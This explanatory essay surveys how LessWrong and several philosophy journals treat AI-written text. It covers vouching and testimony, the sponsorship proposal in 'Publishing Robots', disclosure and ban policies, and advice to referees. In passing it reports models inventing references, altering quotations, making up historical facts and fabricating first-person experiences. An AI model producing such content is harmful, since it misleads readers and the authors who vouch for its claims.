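LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI researchers post, bases its rules for model-written text on an argument from the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. The essay argues that readers care about the mind that produced the words, and that model-written text had no such mind behind it as of 2025.

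Many people would dispute that last claim, but the forum's policy depends only on someone or something other than the named author having produced the text. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the honest answer may be that the author didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, isn't that confident. On this view, passing off a model's text as one's own is bad even if it takes credit from nobody, because it misleads readers about what the author believes.

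One author proposed to the forum's moderators that writers could check every line of a model's draft and declare that they stood behind it as fully as if every word were their own. A moderator agreed that this was roughly the right standard but didn't trust people to apply it to themselves, because new users often made the claim about poor posts and experienced users sometimes did too, though less often. The moderator offered to review such drafts before publication and exempt those that met the standard.

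For factual claims, vouching fixes the problem if the person vouching has checked the sources. That person then has grounds for the claims and can answer questions about them, which satisfies either of the main norms of assertion. If the person catches 90% of the unsupported claims in the 40-claim paper, the chance that at least one remains falls from 55% to about 8%. The seven hours spent checking could also save each later reader the same amount of work.

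To vouch for an inference, an author has to check the sources and understand why the conclusion follows well enough to defend it. Reports of experience are even harder to vouch for, because checking can't make them true. If a model writes "I was surprised by this result", the sentence is true only if the author was surprised. A moderator wrote that when a model has made up such experiences, usually "no amount of editing will restore meaningful testimony". This problem affects philosophers more than most scholars because they constantly appeal to intuitions.

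A person's signature doesn't make a paper more reliable if that person hasn't checked its claims. The forum's earlier rule was that authors who used AI should spend at least one minute per 50 words. That is 160 minutes for an 8,000-word paper, but checking 40 claims at ten minutes each would take 400. Readers can see that someone has vouched for a paper, but not how long that person spent checking it.

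### Working at a hard passage

Philosophers are taught to read charitably, which means looking for the most reasonable interpretation of a text before criticising it. Readers make this effort because they assume the author meant something. Ewesmont, like the commenter who distrusted the difficult passages in Claude's draft, can no longer assume this. She sometimes works at a passage, later finds out that it was nonsense produced by a model, and resents the lost time.

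A model's confused passages can be as fluent as its good ones, so readers who can't tell them apart will sensibly put less effort into all difficult prose by authors they don't know. Some of those authors will be human, and a graduate student with a good but difficult idea stands to lose more from this than a famous professor, whose work people will still read twice because they know the name.

A related worry is the quantity of text. Patrick Lin compares debating people who use AI to facing a "Gish gallop", in which a debater makes so many weak arguments so quickly that nobody can answer them all. He thinks it's reasonable to save time by not reading AI-assisted posts, even though some may be good.

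*Publishing Robots*, by Eva, Hadsell and Huitt, defends publishing machine-written philosophy. An anonymous referee objected that referees normally trust in good faith that an author isn't slipping falsehoods into random parts of a paper, but they can't assume this of an AI. Eva and colleagues answer that companies are competing to make models more accurate, and that referees should be checking arguments anyway. Neither answer gives a reader much reason to persist with an obscure paragraph. Their proposal to require a human sponsor who has vetted the paper is a better answer, because if the sponsor can explain what the paragraph means, the reader again has a reason to work at it.

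### The case for publishing machine-written papers

The main argument of Eva and colleagues is short:

1. Philosophy journals exist mainly to spread excellent philosophy.
2. How a paper came to be written doesn't affect whether it is excellent.
3. So if a model writes an excellent paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it.

They support the second premise with the case of Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. The referees and editors accept it before reading his cover letter, which explains this. They expect most people to agree that the journal should still publish the paper. By "excellent" they mean original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful, and they leave open whether models can yet produce such work.

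Under Eva and colleagues' "Sponsorship Model", at least one person would have to review each AI-written manuscript, check its citations and vouch for it. The sponsor and the editors would be accountable for mistakes. To avoid getting too many submissions, a journal could cap the number of AI papers it reviews each year, require three sponsors for each, or bar sponsors from submitting their own work to that journal for a year. Eva and colleagues add that journals don't always insist on an accountable author, since they publish pseudonymous and posthumous papers.

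They also consider the objection that journals shouldn't give a platform to notoriously unreliable authors. They reply that a news audience has to trust the reporter, but a philosophy paper is supposed to contain its own proof, so readers can judge it for themselves. This is true of the steps of an argument but not of much else in a typical paper, including claims about what Aristotle meant, which objections critics have raised and what most philosophers accept. Readers take those claims on trust or look them up, as they would with a news report.

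Schwitzgebel accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, so he disagrees with Eva and colleagues less than it seems. They ask what a journal should do with a paper it knows to be excellent, while he asks how readers and editors with little time can tell which papers are excellent. Sponsorship partly addresses his concern, but only if sponsors check as carefully as authors would, and he doubts that approving a draft ever involves that much care.

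A deeper disagreement concerns the first premise. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Dan Kaufman argues that philosophers have disagreed about every major question for millennia and will never settle on a set of agreed truths. He sees philosophy as closer to literature, so it matters whose ideas they are and how that person expresses them. A commenter replied that this overlooks philosophy's successes, such as the question of whether matter is made of atoms, which stopped being philosophical because people made progress on it. Even if Kaufman is right about the value of philosophy, a reader can still ask whether a machine-written account of Aristotle is accurate.

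Daniel Greco compares philosophy papers to mathematical proofs, which are valuable for the understanding they give readers. If a model's paper gave the same understanding, he would want journals to publish it, though he hadn't yet seen one that good. He also thinks philosophers who want to keep machines out to protect their own work are like a doctor who hopes nobody else cures cancer, which he considers perverse. Daniel Groll replied, in the same discussion on Daily Nous, that people can benefit from a cancer cure without understanding it, but not from a philosophy paper. If people learn to appreciate philosophy mainly by doing it, handing the work to models could leave nobody able to benefit from the results.

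Partly to prompt debate, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article by Goldstein, most of which Claude had written. The article disclosed Claude's role in the acknowledgments, which the journal prints at the end. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, quotes the editor as hoping that people would ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure. Later the same month, the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content (Daily Nous, *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*).

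The other experiment will take place in 2027, when the Marc Sanders Foundation will offer a one-time prize for essays in the philosophy of mind that may use AI, alongside its traditional prize (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). Entrants must remove anything that reveals whether they used a model, or which one. The judges will therefore have to assess the essays on their merits alone, much as Eva and colleagues recommend. However, readers may not learn much about models from the winning essay, because entrants can also write without one.

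### What journals and forums now require

The journal *Ethics* announced its AI policy in December 2025. Under the policy, reproduced in Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, AI tools can't be authors or co-authors, and people who break the rules may be banned from submitting or reviewing. The editor's earlier proposals, described in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, include useful advice about objections. An author who learns of an objection from ChatGPT should ideally find out who first raised it and cite that person, just as one would credit Rawls rather than a colleague who passed on his point. An author who did this would also discover when a "standard objection" had no source.

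The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* (BJPS, 2026) explains its AI rules by describing philosophy as conducted "by persons, for persons" and aimed at understanding as well as truth. It strongly discourages using AI to produce arguments, examples or summaries of other people's work, or even to improve readability. Editors are more likely to reject a paper without review the more its author uses AI in these ways. Authors must also declare all AI use, including the tools, the dates and, in complex cases, the exact prompts. These declarations would help a reader trace an unsupported claim, but they also require authors to give editors grounds for rejecting their papers.

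The Open Library of Humanities' *AI policy* takes nearly the opposite approach. It accepts that authors can't know about and declare every use of AI, since ordinary software now has it built in. It instead requires authors to check everything thoroughly and take sole responsibility for any errors.

Several Chinese journals go further than *BJPS*. They now refuse manuscripts that AI has written or even polished, according to 钟 (2026), *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行*. One, which publishes research on Mount Wutai, had received papers with altered quotations, invented references and made-up historical facts. Another, *Qingnian Xuebao*, argues much as Schwitzgebel does that an idea can't be separated from its wording. It also admits that it can't reliably detect AI use, even in articles it has already published.

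According to Entangled Text's *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026), editors at *The New Atlantis*, an American magazine about science and technology, will presume that AI wrote any text that reads like AI unless the writer shows otherwise. The magazine's unsolicited submissions had risen from under 10 a month before ChatGPT to 83 in July 2026, so the editors understandably want a quick rule. But an honest writer can sound like a model, and one who kept no drafts may be unable to prove that they wrote the text.

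| | What authors may do with AI | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| *Ethics* | Use it, but not as an author | Possible ban from submitting or reviewing |
| BJPS | Use it if they declare it, at growing risk of rejection | Possible retraction |
| *Philosophy & Public Affairs* | Not submit AI-authored content | |
| OLH | Use it, with thorough checking | The author is responsible for all errors |
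| LessWrong | Post model-written text in labelled blocks | Automatic rejection if a detector's score is too high |
| *The New Atlantis* | Nothing, not even grammar fixes | The writer must prove the text is human |

LessWrong labels passages instead of whole works. Text that a model wrote or substantially revised goes in a marked block with the model's name, while light edits and research help need no label. A reader can then take the unmarked text as the author's own word. Several users objected that careful work by a person and a model together doesn't divide into blocks, and that readers would skip anything labeled. Still, a label on a passage is more informative than a statement at the end of a paper, because it identifies the sentences that need checking.

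### Advice to referees who suspect a model

Daily Nous advises referees who suspect that a manuscript is partly machine-written to remember first that they may be wrong, or that the journal may allow what the author did. They should then stop reviewing, so that the suspicion doesn't colour their assessment, and send the editor a few suspect passages with brief reasons. They shouldn't put the manuscript through a detector, because that may breach confidentiality and because detectors seem unreliable. Unreliability is now a weaker objection, at least when the best detectors are used on whole documents, but the confidentiality objection still holds, and *BJPS* explicitly forbids referees to give manuscripts to Pangram.

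A referee who suspects that a model wrote a submission may still have to review it if the editor isn't convinced. One associate professor was completely convinced within about 20 minutes that AI had written most of a submission, but the editor was less sure. The professor recommended rejection and then had to write comments for an author who might not have written the paper. A commenter suggested recommending rejection but refusing to provide comments, since the author could feed them to the model to get the next version. That would be unfair to a human author whom the referee had misjudged.

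Graham Harman and Greco review a paper's faults, which requires no proof that a model wrote it. In one article Harman reviewed, at least half the sentences were little more than lists of terms separated by commas, which would have been reason enough to reject a human's paper. Greco likewise recommends rejection without mentioning AI. This approach also gives an honest author something to fix. It won't catch a well-organised paper that misreports its sources, so a suspicious referee should also look up a few citations, starting with those the conclusion depends on.

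### Where trust need not rest on the author

In mathematics, a reader can sometimes check a result without trusting its author. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, is a constant other than zero. A reader can check the counterexample by confirming that the determinant is such a constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse.

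Long proofs can be checked similarly with a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. A reader then relies on the checker instead of the author. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary language. The Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, which Lin quotes in the discussion on Daily Nous, identifies this translation as the difficulty with formal proofs.

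Lin thinks philosophy is different because most of its claims have no such check. Braham replies that some do. Careful argument might settle, for example, whether Kant's several formulations of his basic moral principle are equivalent. But someone first has to decide what each formulation means, and philosophers disagree about that more than mathematicians disagree about what a polynomial is.

Even a correct proof may not be worth reading. Kenny Easwaran recounts a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had used AI to generate about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about. Only about ten were worth reading, partly because many of the others were badly written.
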